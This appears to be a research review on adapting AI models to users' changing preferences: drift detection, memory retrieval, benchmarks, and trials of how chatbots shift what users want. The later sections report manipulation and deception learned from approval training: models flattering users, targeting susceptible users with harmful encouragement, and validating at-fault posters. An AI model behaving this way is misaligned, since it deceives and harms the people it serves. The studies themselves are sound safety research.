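An early method for language models used the same exponential fading. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) modified direct preference optimisation so that each comparison's contribution to the training loss is multiplied by γ, a number below 1, for every time step since the comparison was made. They split the error into a learning part, caused by too little data, and a tracking part, caused by outdated data. A smaller γ reduces the tracking error but increases the learning error.

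One experiment spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps. One automatic scorer chose the preferred answers before a change point, and another chose them afterwards. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the data reflect the current preference, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 those data get about 65% of the total weight. When the change was late and affected most comparisons, the modified method beat ordinary training by as much as 20% in predicting current preferences. It also gained nearly 10% when preferences moved gradually from American survey opinions to those of another country, and did no worse when preferences stayed the same. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help much.

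To use the method, a developer needs to know roughly how much preferences change. The theoretical choice of γ depends on a known limit on the total drift, and in one set of experiments Son and colleagues calculated γ from the change point itself, which no developer would know in advance. They also trained one model on pooled data in which all preferences changed at the same time. Individual users change at different times and in different directions, so a developer would have to apply the discount to each user's own data, which are already scarce.

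### When a preference changes all at once

The fading weight suits gradual drift, but a preference that has been stable for years may jump after the birth of a child or a new job. Suppose someone's preference has long been 2 points above average and jumps to 2 points below. In a system tuned to slow drift, with f = 0.99, the estimate doesn't fall below average until the fifth new rating, even if every new rating is exactly −2. With f = 0.9, it does so on the second, but the estimate contains about two and a half times as much noise while the preference is stable.

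The system can avoid much of this problem by detecting the change. When a surprising rating arrives, it can compare how likely that rating would be if the preference had stayed the same with how likely it would be if the preference had changed. Suppose the system is confident that the preference was 2, there is a 1 in 50 chance of a change since the last session, and a changed preference is a fresh draw from the population. With T = S = 1, a single rating of −2 makes a change 94% likely. A single rating of 0 makes it only about 10% likely, and it takes three in a row to reach roughly 80%. Once the system is fairly sure of a change, it can drop the old ratings and start again from the average.

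The 94% figure depends on the noise following a bell curve, where very large errors almost never happen. Real ratings can contain very large errors, as the conflicting scores for identical replies in PRISM showed, so a system should wait for a second surprising answer before it discards months of history.

Nor does a change in one preference make everything else out of date. Someone who starts to want longer answers still wants accurate ones. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, built a small network that selects among candidate answers and forgets only part of what it has learned. It works like this:

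1. Predict the user's rating of each candidate, and add a bonus for candidates whose rating is uncertain.
2. Show the candidate with the highest total and observe the rating.
3. If the prediction error is larger than this user's recent average, raise the uncertainty for the combination of user and answer features that produced the error, and leave the rest alone.
4. Update the average error, which makes the bonus larger for users whom the network predicts badly.

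The bonus matters because the network receives a rating only for the answer it shows. If it always shows short answers, it may never learn that the user has started to like long ones. But trying other answers can give the user worse ones when the preference hasn't changed, and Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy proved that no fixed amount of exploration is best for both stable and changing preferences. *PREFER* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety in personalised summaries of product reviews. Its estimates lagged behind a gradual, simulated change, and the version that selected its evidence partly at random recovered better.

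Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested their method on PRISM ratings, but simulated changes in preference by reversing some users' ratings so that their best answer became their worst. With a moderate amount of reversal, the method beat one that always showed the answer with the highest predicted rating by 4.0 points, and methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. A model that never updated did worse than random choice. When preferences were stable, the method did about as well as always showing the answer with the highest predicted rating.

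This is good evidence for selective forgetting, but weaker evidence for detecting change. Any error above the recent average triggered step 3, which happened in about 40% of interactions. The proof of "one-interaction" detection means that the average error rises quickly after a change, but it would rise just as quickly after one careless rating. Real changes are also rarely complete reversals, and smaller ones would be harder to detect.

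### Learning from what the user writes next

Most users never rate anything, but they do complain, ask for rewrites and say what they wanted instead. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train the model directly on these follow-up messages, with a method called SDPO. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The training step calculates the probability of every word in that reply twice, once from the original conversation and once with the objection added to the prompt. Each word then gets the score

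log (probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

A word whose probability falls from 50% to 5% scores −2.3, and training makes it less likely. If the follow-up is unrelated to the reply, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues had a language model play a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. A judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. In another run, they reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions. The model soon reversed its behaviour, but they show this only as a curve and give no recovery time. The method could also add compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

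The same language model played the user and judged the answers, which probably inflates these figures. A simulated user also objects consistently, whereas a real one may give up, or ask for a formal rewrite because one email is going to the boss. SDPO has no separate step for deciding whether a request reflects a lasting preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained on 14,000 real conversations, with modest gains on general benchmarks for most models, but this improved a shared model and didn't test adaptation to individuals. They warn that users could steer a model that learns this way towards unsafe behaviour.

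Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, keep the model's weights fixed after training and have it rewrite a user profile at every turn instead. The profile is a list of attributes and values. During training, a small model talks to simulated users played by GPT-4o-mini and earns one reward for an accurate profile and another for a reply that fits it. The profile reward is

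2 × correct entries / (entries in the model's profile + entries in the true profile)

If the true profile has ten entries and the model lists eight, six of them correct, the reward is 12/18, or 0.67. Omitted entries and made-up entries both lower the reward.

When Zhao and colleagues changed the simulated user's profile at the sixth turn, their model's replies scored 70.27 out of 100 on that turn and 82.43 by the ninth. The score of a version trained with direct preference optimisation fell from 71.62 to 25.68 and recovered little. This is the clearest adaptation result among these methods, but it provides little evidence about preferences that change over several months, because the change takes place within one short conversation with a simulated user instructed to reveal its preferences gradually.

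Rewriting a profile at every turn also makes it more likely that passing remarks will corrupt it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a calculation in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*. Suppose a profile assigns 95% probability to a user's true preference and 5% to a wrong one, which is a log-odds of 2.9. If one turn in five contains a misleading hint that lowers the log-odds by 0.5, and the other turns contain no evidence either way, the log-odds fall by an average of 0.1 per turn. After 30 turns, the profile rates the wrong preference about as likely as the true one, even though the user's preference has not changed. Regular evidence for the true preference would prevent this, but people seldom repeat a preference that the system already follows.

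One remedy is to make the model choose, for each attribute, whether to commit new evidence to the profile, defer until the evidence is clearer, or ignore it. If the model commits, a second calculation sets the size of the update, based partly on how ambiguous the evidence is and how much it conflicts with the profile. "I'm vegetarian now" could change the profile, while "maybe something without meat tonight" would not. This lets the model treat a clear statement differently from a hint, but the trade-off between stability and adaptation remains, because a model that defers too often will miss real changes.

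### Memories that record a change

Systems that store past conversations still hold the old preference after the user has replaced it. Their search usually ranks past messages by similarity to the new request, so an outdated message can rank as high as a current one. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, a keen meat-eater had given up pork. The search returned old orders for pork hotpot and missed the change, whereas notes kept up to date by the assistant included it.

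Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, rank past messages by usefulness instead, measured by how much each message raises the probability that a small language model gives to the right answer. A message that raises it from 25% to 75% scores ln 3, or about 1.1, while one that is merely on the same topic scores near 0. Since the right answer isn't available for a user's real question, they train another model to predict which messages would score well. Averaged over four benchmarks, their system answered 84.94% of questions correctly, against 65.64% for the best alternative. The comparison may favour their system, which had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks. Also, some of the test questions don't involve a changed preference.

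*TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each preference change as a record containing the old preference, the new one, the kind of change, the reason and the date from which the new one applies. For example, a record might describe a user's switch from quick solo workouts to long group outings after joining a hiking club. The system sets aside new messages that are on a familiar topic but mention unfamiliar people, places or activities. After it has collected several, a language model compares them with older facts and writes a record if it finds a change. To answer a question, the system looks up relevant facts, then follows the records linked to them.

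On PersonaMem, a benchmark of long simulated histories, *TRANSMEM* had the best overall score in all four combinations of model and history length. The largest gain was 4.84 points, from 64.42% to 69.26%. Searching the records as ordinary text gave a smaller gain than following the links, so the structure seems to help.

The gain is less clear on the questions that matter most here, the 689 about the user's latest preference in the longer histories. With the smaller model, *TRANSMEM* answered 56.75% of these correctly, against 56.60% for a plain similarity search. With the larger model, it answered 69.23% correctly, against 70.54% for a competing memory system. Its advantage came mostly from questions about applying preferences in new situations and recalling shared facts. The quality of the records is also limited by the language model that writes them, which must detect that a preference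 has changed before it can record the change.

### A change that the user never states

HorizonBench tests whether models notice when a user's preferences have changed. Li and colleagues used human ratings to set how often life events change preferences, then had language models write six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Each user's history averages about 4,300 turns, roughly the length of a 400-page book. When a life event changes a preference, a conversation mentions the event but not the new preference, though the user may later act on that preference.

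In one example, a restaurant owner likes comforting stories when she is upset. After a fire, a heritage award and other events, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence, and the model must choose between a story, a three-step plan, questions to reflect on, quick tips and gentle sympathy. All five replies suit the moment, but only the plan matches her current preference. Because the story matches her old one, Li and colleagues can tell whether a model that chooses wrongly has failed to update or has picked a reply that matches neither preference.

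Twenty-five models were tested on 4,245 questions, 59% of them about a preference that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, including GPT-5 at 13.5%.

These scores are low partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. If the models had guessed independently, a third of the questions would have passed (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Only 9.4% did, so the models must often have been able to pick out the right answer from the options. In the remaining questions, the right reply looks unlikely without knowledge of the user. A tested model that gets little from the history chooses much as those five models did, and so does worse than chance. Four of the 25 tested models were also among the five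 used for selection. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to answer wrongly, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

The 52.8% therefore does not estimate how often an assistant would get a user's preference right. Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative, and they show that change has a fairly small effect. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the averages were close, at 25.1% and 27.9%. Most of the difficulty is in finding any preference in such a long history.

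The models' wrong answers also matched the old preference 29.2% of the time, somewhat more than the 25% expected if errors fell evenly on the four wrong options. This excess came almost entirely from histories written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two generators. However, wrong answers matched the old preference much more often (47.7%) in a version with shorter histories that tested preferences within two weeks of their last mention, so the length of the histories can't be the whole explanation.

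On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history but between 40.3% and 42.8% with only ten turns, chosen by keywords, similarity of meaning or recency. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random draw would (22.1%). A conversation about a fire, for example, has few words in common with a request for encouragement. Mem0, which writes memories as the conversations arrive, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1, about the same as GPT-4.1 with the full history (19.3%).

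### What one added sentence changed

Li and colleagues tested whether the newest models fail to find the evidence or fail to draw the conclusion from it. They put 200 questions about changed preferences to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, varying the input. The first input contained only the relevant conversations, in which the user expresses the old preference, mentions the event and sometimes expresses the new preference. The second added one sentence in which the user states the change outright. In a third test, the models took notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference, and then answered from the notes.

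| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing all the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so finding the relevant ones was not the main obstacle on these questions. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon (95% confidence intervals 14.5 to 29.5 and 3 to 19). A paraphrase that avoided naming the new preference worked almost as well, so the models probably weren't just matching words. They could use the change when told about it, but often didn't infer it from the event.

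The poor results from notes suggest a risk for memories like *TRANSMEM*. A model that doesn't recognise a change when it reads the conversation will write down the old preference and lose the details that might have revealed the change later.

Failure to infer the change explains only some of the errors, because GPT-6 Astra still chose the wrong reply about half the time after the user had stated the new preference. Some of these errors may occur because the replies are ambiguous. When the two models were given single replies and had to name the preference behind each, their answers matched the benchmark's label about 82% of the time. GPT-6 Astra may also have chosen a different reply because it seemed to suit the moment better, regardless of the user's usual preference.

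### How far a simulated change can be trusted

A language model generated each life event together with the preferences it changes, so that model's output determined which answers count as correct. Li and colleagues checked these answers against human judgement on 60 questions. Three annotators read the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had written about the event, then picked the new preference from five options. The majority choice matched the benchmark's answer 86.7% of the time. On the 42 questions where all three annotators matched it, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%, so unclear questions can't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's errors.

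The annotators had a much easier task, though, because they knew which preference to think about and which conversation mattered. Their agreement shows that people share an idea of how a fire or a promotion would affect someone. It doesn't show that real people change that way, and the human ratings suggest they often don't.

Training a model to do well on HorizonBench could therefore make it infer changes too readily. An assistant that silently dropped a user's old preferences after the user mentioned a new job would usually be wrong, because most of those preferences would still hold. The benchmark forces the model to pick a reply, whereas a real assistant can ask the user about a possible change.

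## Preferences that the assistant itself changes

Premise 4 is that the system's earlier behaviour did not create the user preference it has learned. Methods for updating user profiles don't check this, because they adapt to any lasting change. If a chatbot's warmth has made a user want a warmer chatbot, a system that detects this change perfectly will become warmer still.

A preference that someone else has influenced isn't always worse than the one it replaces. A good tutor may give a pupil a taste for harder problems, and people go to therapy partly to change what they want. Evidence that assistants change what people want is therefore not enough to decide whether a system should follow the new preference.

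### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from two trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the larger trial, a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled its friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations to make it more relationship-seeking or subtracted to make it less so. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

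Each participant got one of five strengths at random and talked about either emotional topics or British politics. In the other trial, 1,506 people each had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so each change accounted for about half of the narrowing. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable over the month and were almost the same for both kinds of chatbot. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made no detectable difference to any of these ratings.

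Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with more relationship-seeking chatbots. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Over the same period, they felt less and less understood by the chatbot. A month of relationship-seeking conversations had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health.

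The strongest evidence against premise 4 is that participants who had relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot were afterwards more interested in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). The chatbot's behaviour probably caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and adjusted for what people had wanted beforehand. The difference is modest, though, and it concerns what people said they intended to do. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

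Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, since random changes in the two ratings would put about a quarter of people in this group. The difference between versions of the chatbot is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

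### Training on first impressions

Developers usually collect preference data from people who are new to the model, as in PRISM. A reward model fitted to first-session ratings from this trial would favour relationship-seeking answers by 11 points, nearly three times the gap that remained after twenty sessions. Recruiting more people for a first session would reduce noise but wouldn't correct this bias. If the gap kept narrowing at the same rate, it would close after about eleven more sessions, although it may well level off before then.

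Optimisation can then amplify the bias, just as it turned a mild preference for long answers into a near-unanimous one. This may be one reason models have become friendlier. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the models' scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was not far from the moderate level that participants found most engaging, while the most relationship-seeking version put people off. The trend fits the idea that developers have trained on short-term approval, but doesn't prove it.

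Developers could collect ratings after a month of use instead. This would remove much of the novelty effect, but the chatbot would already have influenced the raters. The result would also depend on what raters were asked. By the end of the month, relationship-seeking versions had lost most of their lead in how engaging people found them, while people's wish for future companionship had grown. A developer who trained on return visits might therefore strengthen an attachment that users enjoy less and less.

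### Whom people turn to next

An assistant can also change whether people take their problems to an AI or to another person. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this, with 944 people in the final analysis. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or a stranger. They then had a five-minute text conversation with one of the two, assigned at random regardless of their choice. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

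Most of this gap seems to come from the conversations with strangers. The share of people who wanted an AI rose by only about two points, from 68%, among those who talked to the chatbot, but fell from 62% to 45.5% among those who talked to a stranger. The questions before and after differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but talking to a stranger apparently changed more minds than talking to a chatbot. People found the strangers much less judgemental than they had expected.

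Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment with OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, participants answered one question about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and another about whether they would choose to discuss them with a person.

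| Topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Adjusted for initial preferences, the odds of choosing an AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4). They were 2.25 times as high in the group that could discuss anything (1.6 to 3.3). The second result is probably more relevant to everyday use, because nobody told these people to talk about their feelings. On average, only about a tenth of their conversations were about emotional support.

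One reason for caution is that the groups differed before the experiment, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, random assignment would rarely produce such a gap. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group. Adjusting for initial preferences reduces this problem but may not remove it. The answers also describe what people expected to do, which may differ from what they later did.

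Some of the change may be ordinary learning. After five minutes with the chatbot, participants in the earlier experiments considered it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Most people wouldn't call it manipulation if someone tried a new restaurant and came to prefer it. But a record of only the new preference doesn't show whether better information or growing attachment produced it.

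Premise 4 therefore looks doubtful for companionship and emotional support. It looks much less doubtful for practical matters such as the length or format of an answer, though neither study tested those directly.

### When actions can change the reward

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, which affects the next state and earns a reward. The reward function, which says how much each outcome is worth, stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their Dynamic Reward MDP, the reward function depends on the user's state of mind, written θ, and the system's actions can change θ:

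chance of the next state and next θ = T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

reward = R_θ(state, action, next state)

Here θ includes anything that affects how the user evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs or mood. The same answer can therefore have different values under the user's present θ and a later θ. "Maximise the total reward" has no definite meaning until someone decides which θ to use for each step.

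Suppose an assistant answers a user ten times, and each answer is either frank or flattering. At first, a frank answer is worth 1 to the user and a flattering one is worth 0. After two flattering answers, the user develops a lasting taste for flattery, so each later flattering answer is worth 3, while a frank one is still worth 1.

| Preference that counts | Ten frank answers | Ten flattering answers |
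|---|---|---|
| The one held at the start | 10 | 0 |
| The one held at each turn | 10 | 24 |
| The one held at the end | 10 | 30 |

In the middle row, flattery gets a rating of 0 for the first two turns and 3 for each of the other eight. A system trained to maximise the total of the user's ratings will therefore learn to flatter. It can learn this without intending to change the user, because training reinforces whichever sequence of answers gets the highest total.

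The length of the conversation matters too. Over n turns, flattery scores 3(n − 2) and frankness scores n, so flattery scores higher once there are more than three turns. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two possible preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. A system that maximises turn-by-turn ratings and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward afterwards is higher than any it could get without the change.

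Limiting a system to considering only the next answer is not a reliable safeguard. In this example, such a system would stay frank with a new user, but it would still flatter somebody who already liked flattery. Some kinds of influence are also rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust later, so a recommender system has to consider later effects to learn to avoid it.

Comparing 24 with 10 also assumes that a rating of 3 from the changed user means three times as much as a rating of 1 from the original user. Carroll and colleagues note that comparisons between a person's selves at different times are contested. Someone who has simply become more enthusiastic may give higher ratings without being any better off.

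The trials give little support to the assumption that flattery becomes worth 3. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study found the friendlier chatbot less engaging over time, so repeated exposure to warmth did not make it more rewarding, at least by that measure. The effect of flattery may differ, so a similar trial with flattery would be useful.

### What models learn from user approval

Training on approval can lead a model to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. Some of these users gave positive feedback when the model encouraged choices that would harm them. Even when such users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage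 their harmful choices, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard tests often showed no increase in flattery or toxic language after this training. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out harmful conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. However, susceptible users were fairly easy to recognise in the simulation because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

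Real users also approve of some worrying conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might undermine users' control over their own beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was lower when there were signs of actual distortion in users' value judgements or actions, and these signs often included expressions of regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

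A model can target particular users only if it can tell them apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can't. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations with simulated users and rewarded it according to each user's emotional reaction. The share of users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from 0% to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of these posts.

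Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the proportion of validation-seekers in training, and stayed at about 34% when there were none. Asking for honesty made little difference. In the runs with the most validation-seekers, the share rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. The trained model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it was more likely to side with both.

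When the model could instead see what each user wanted during training, it sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault posters less often than before training. A user profile could have the same effect by revealing who wants validation. Training a shared model on approval imposes some people's taste for validation on everybody. Personalisation can spare those who want frankness, but the model then tells the others almost nothing except what they want to hear.

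Both experiments used small models and simulated users, but the problem also occurs in products. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether flattery makes users want more of it, since their simulated users' goals never changed.

### Which preference should count

If an assistant can change what a user wants, its developer has to decide what to do when the earlier and later preferences conflict. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Refusing may be paternalistic, but ordering the burger may defeat the purpose of her original request.

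Counting only the initial preference seems to remove the incentive to make users easier to please, and in the ten-turn example it favours frankness. But it also holds people to what they once wanted. Someone who initially prefers flattery will keep getting it, even after coming to prefer frank answers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Counting the initial preference can also push people into changes that make them miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial preference encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one.

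When the standard is the user's current preference, flattery wins by 24 to 10, because the system gets credit for satisfying a taste that it created. Recommender systems effectively use this standard when they maximise clicks. It is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it.

People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to evaluate a conversation by the user's final preference. A pupil, for example, may appreciate a strict teacher only after the exam. However, this standard ignores every earlier objection, so a system that completely wins the user over gets the highest score for the whole conversation. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training resembles this approach, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

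A reflective preference is what someone would want if they were well informed and calm and had time to think. This seems the most attractive standard, since people would presumably reject many manipulated preferences if they understood where those came from. However, nobody can observe reflective preferences. A developer could try to correct people's choices for their biases, but would need to know the biases first, and in general nobody can learn both the biases and the underlying preferences from choices alone. The developer also can't ask people under ideal conditions, because nobody is ever fully informed and impartial.

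Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a more practical version. They accept that assistants will influence people, and want to limit how. The assistant would pursue the user's wellbeing subject to several constraints. One is that the user, looking back with their final preferences, shouldn't strongly prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. In the ten-turn example, though, constant flattery passes this test, because no other sequence of answers scores higher under the final preference. The proposal therefore depends on its other constraints, including limits on manipulation, and someone has to decide how strict to make them.

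Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Three of them are the initial, current and final preferences. A fourth looks only one step ahead, and a fifth uses whichever single preference the developer considers correct, which could be a reflective one. The other three compare the user's life with what it would have been without the assistant:

- Judge outcomes by the preferences the user would have developed without the assistant. This prevents the assistant from taking credit for tastes it created, but it can still encourage the unhappy poet. Randomised trials can estimate those preferences for a group, but not for one user.
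- Forbid the assistant to affect how preferences develop at all. This would rule out the good tutor as well as the flatterer.
- Act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the user might come to hold, and don't pass up an option that is better under one of those preferences and no worse under the rest.

The last of these, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, is the most cautious about harming any version of the user. Its result in the ten-turn example depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means giving no answers, which is worth 0 under both preferences, frankness and flattery are both acceptable, because flattery is no worse than silence even to the original user. If it means answering as the ordinary frank assistant would, only frankness is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, so the criterion may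 often recommend it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight formulas either can lead to undesirable influence or is so cautious that the assistant often can't do anything useful. They also give two examples that cast doubt on whether a better formula would solve the problem. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it does, she will be glad and want more nudges. The two cases have exactly the same rewards and the same effects of actions on preferences, yet many people would side with Bob as he was before the change and with Diana as she is after it.

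Any rule that uses only these numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong by that standard. The difference may lie in how the change happens, since conspiracy theories mislead Bob, while Diana can see what the trainer is doing and why. A user profile that holds only the latest preference leaves this out. To account for it, a system would also need to record the user's earlier preferences and the assistant's behaviour when they changed.

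## Whether people prefer personalised answers

Premise 5 is that the tailored answer is better for the user. A system can learn a real, lasting preference and still use it badly, for instance by mentioning someone's job in answers that have nothing to do with work. The obvious test is to show people personalised and ordinary answers without telling them which is which. The test shows which answers people like, but they may like answers that don't help them.

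Many people say they want personalisation. In *PRISM-X*, the 530 returning PRISM participants could revise their earlier instructions for an ideal AI model, and 49.8% then asked for personalised guidance, up from 42.2%. Their preference for personalisation was much less clear in blind comparisons.

### Personal training against pooled training

*PRISM-X* compared four models:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it for conversation.
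- The pooled model was the base model after direct preference optimisation on everybody's PRISM ratings.
- The personal model trained on the same ratings, but also learned ten "soft tokens" for each participant. These are lists of numbers that act like extra words in front of that person's prompts.
- The prompted model had no PRISM training. Its prompt described the participant, using either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of their PRISM answers and conversations. Some participants got the 8B version and others a larger one, with 70 billion parameters.

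Each person's soft tokens are a weighted mix of patterns shared by all users, much like the features in PReF. Training uses every comparison twice, once with the person's own tokens and once with a generic set for new users.

The participants came from 52 countries and completed four rounds in September 2025. Three rounds repeated the kinds of conversation in PRISM, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message and picked the best of four answers. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated them. The order of the models was random, and participants didn't know which was which.

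| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to base | Rating out of 100, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 |

The first two rows matter most because both models learned from the same ratings, but only the personal model took account of who was asking. Its rating was 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8), which is a quarter of its gain over the base model. Pooled training accounts for the other three quarters. In head-to-head rankings, participants put the personal model above the pooled one 51% of the time (49% to 53%).

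Even the estimate of 1.46 points may be too high. Server errors interrupted the pooled model more often than the others, and the estimate depends on a statistical adjustment for those interruptions. When the researchers instead left out the affected conversations, rounds or participants, the gap shrank to between 0.4 and 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

A small average gain could come from a large benefit to a few people. If one participant in ten gained 15 points and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 1.5 points. The pooled model was also a strong baseline because its training data included these participants' ratings. If they returned to topics they had discussed in 2023, the model may already have learned their preferences on those topics.

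Some of the personal information may also have been out of date after 22 months. Participants mostly stood by their written instructions, and the 47% who edited them usually made small changes. But the soft tokens came from ratings of particular answers, which may be less stable. Fitting new tokens to recent ratings would show whether outdated ratings were the problem. Giving participants a model with somebody else's tokens would be another useful test, because the personal and pooled models also differ in how they were trained.

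### Longer answers and the feeling of being known

Length explains much of the difference between the models. The two trained models' first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, being 49 characters longer than the base model's answers would multiply the trained models' odds by 1.25, and being 44 characters shorter would multiply the prompted model's odds by 0.82.

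The actual odds for first answers, relative to the base model, were 1.31 for the pooled model, 1.46 for the personal model and 0.80 for the prompted model. Length could therefore explain most of the pooled model's advantage and nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage, although longer answers may also contain more useful content. More of the personal model's advantage remains unexplained, which is probably the best evidence in the study that the soft tokens captured something useful.

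The poor result for prompting shouldn't count heavily against the memory features in commercial products. The researchers used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models.

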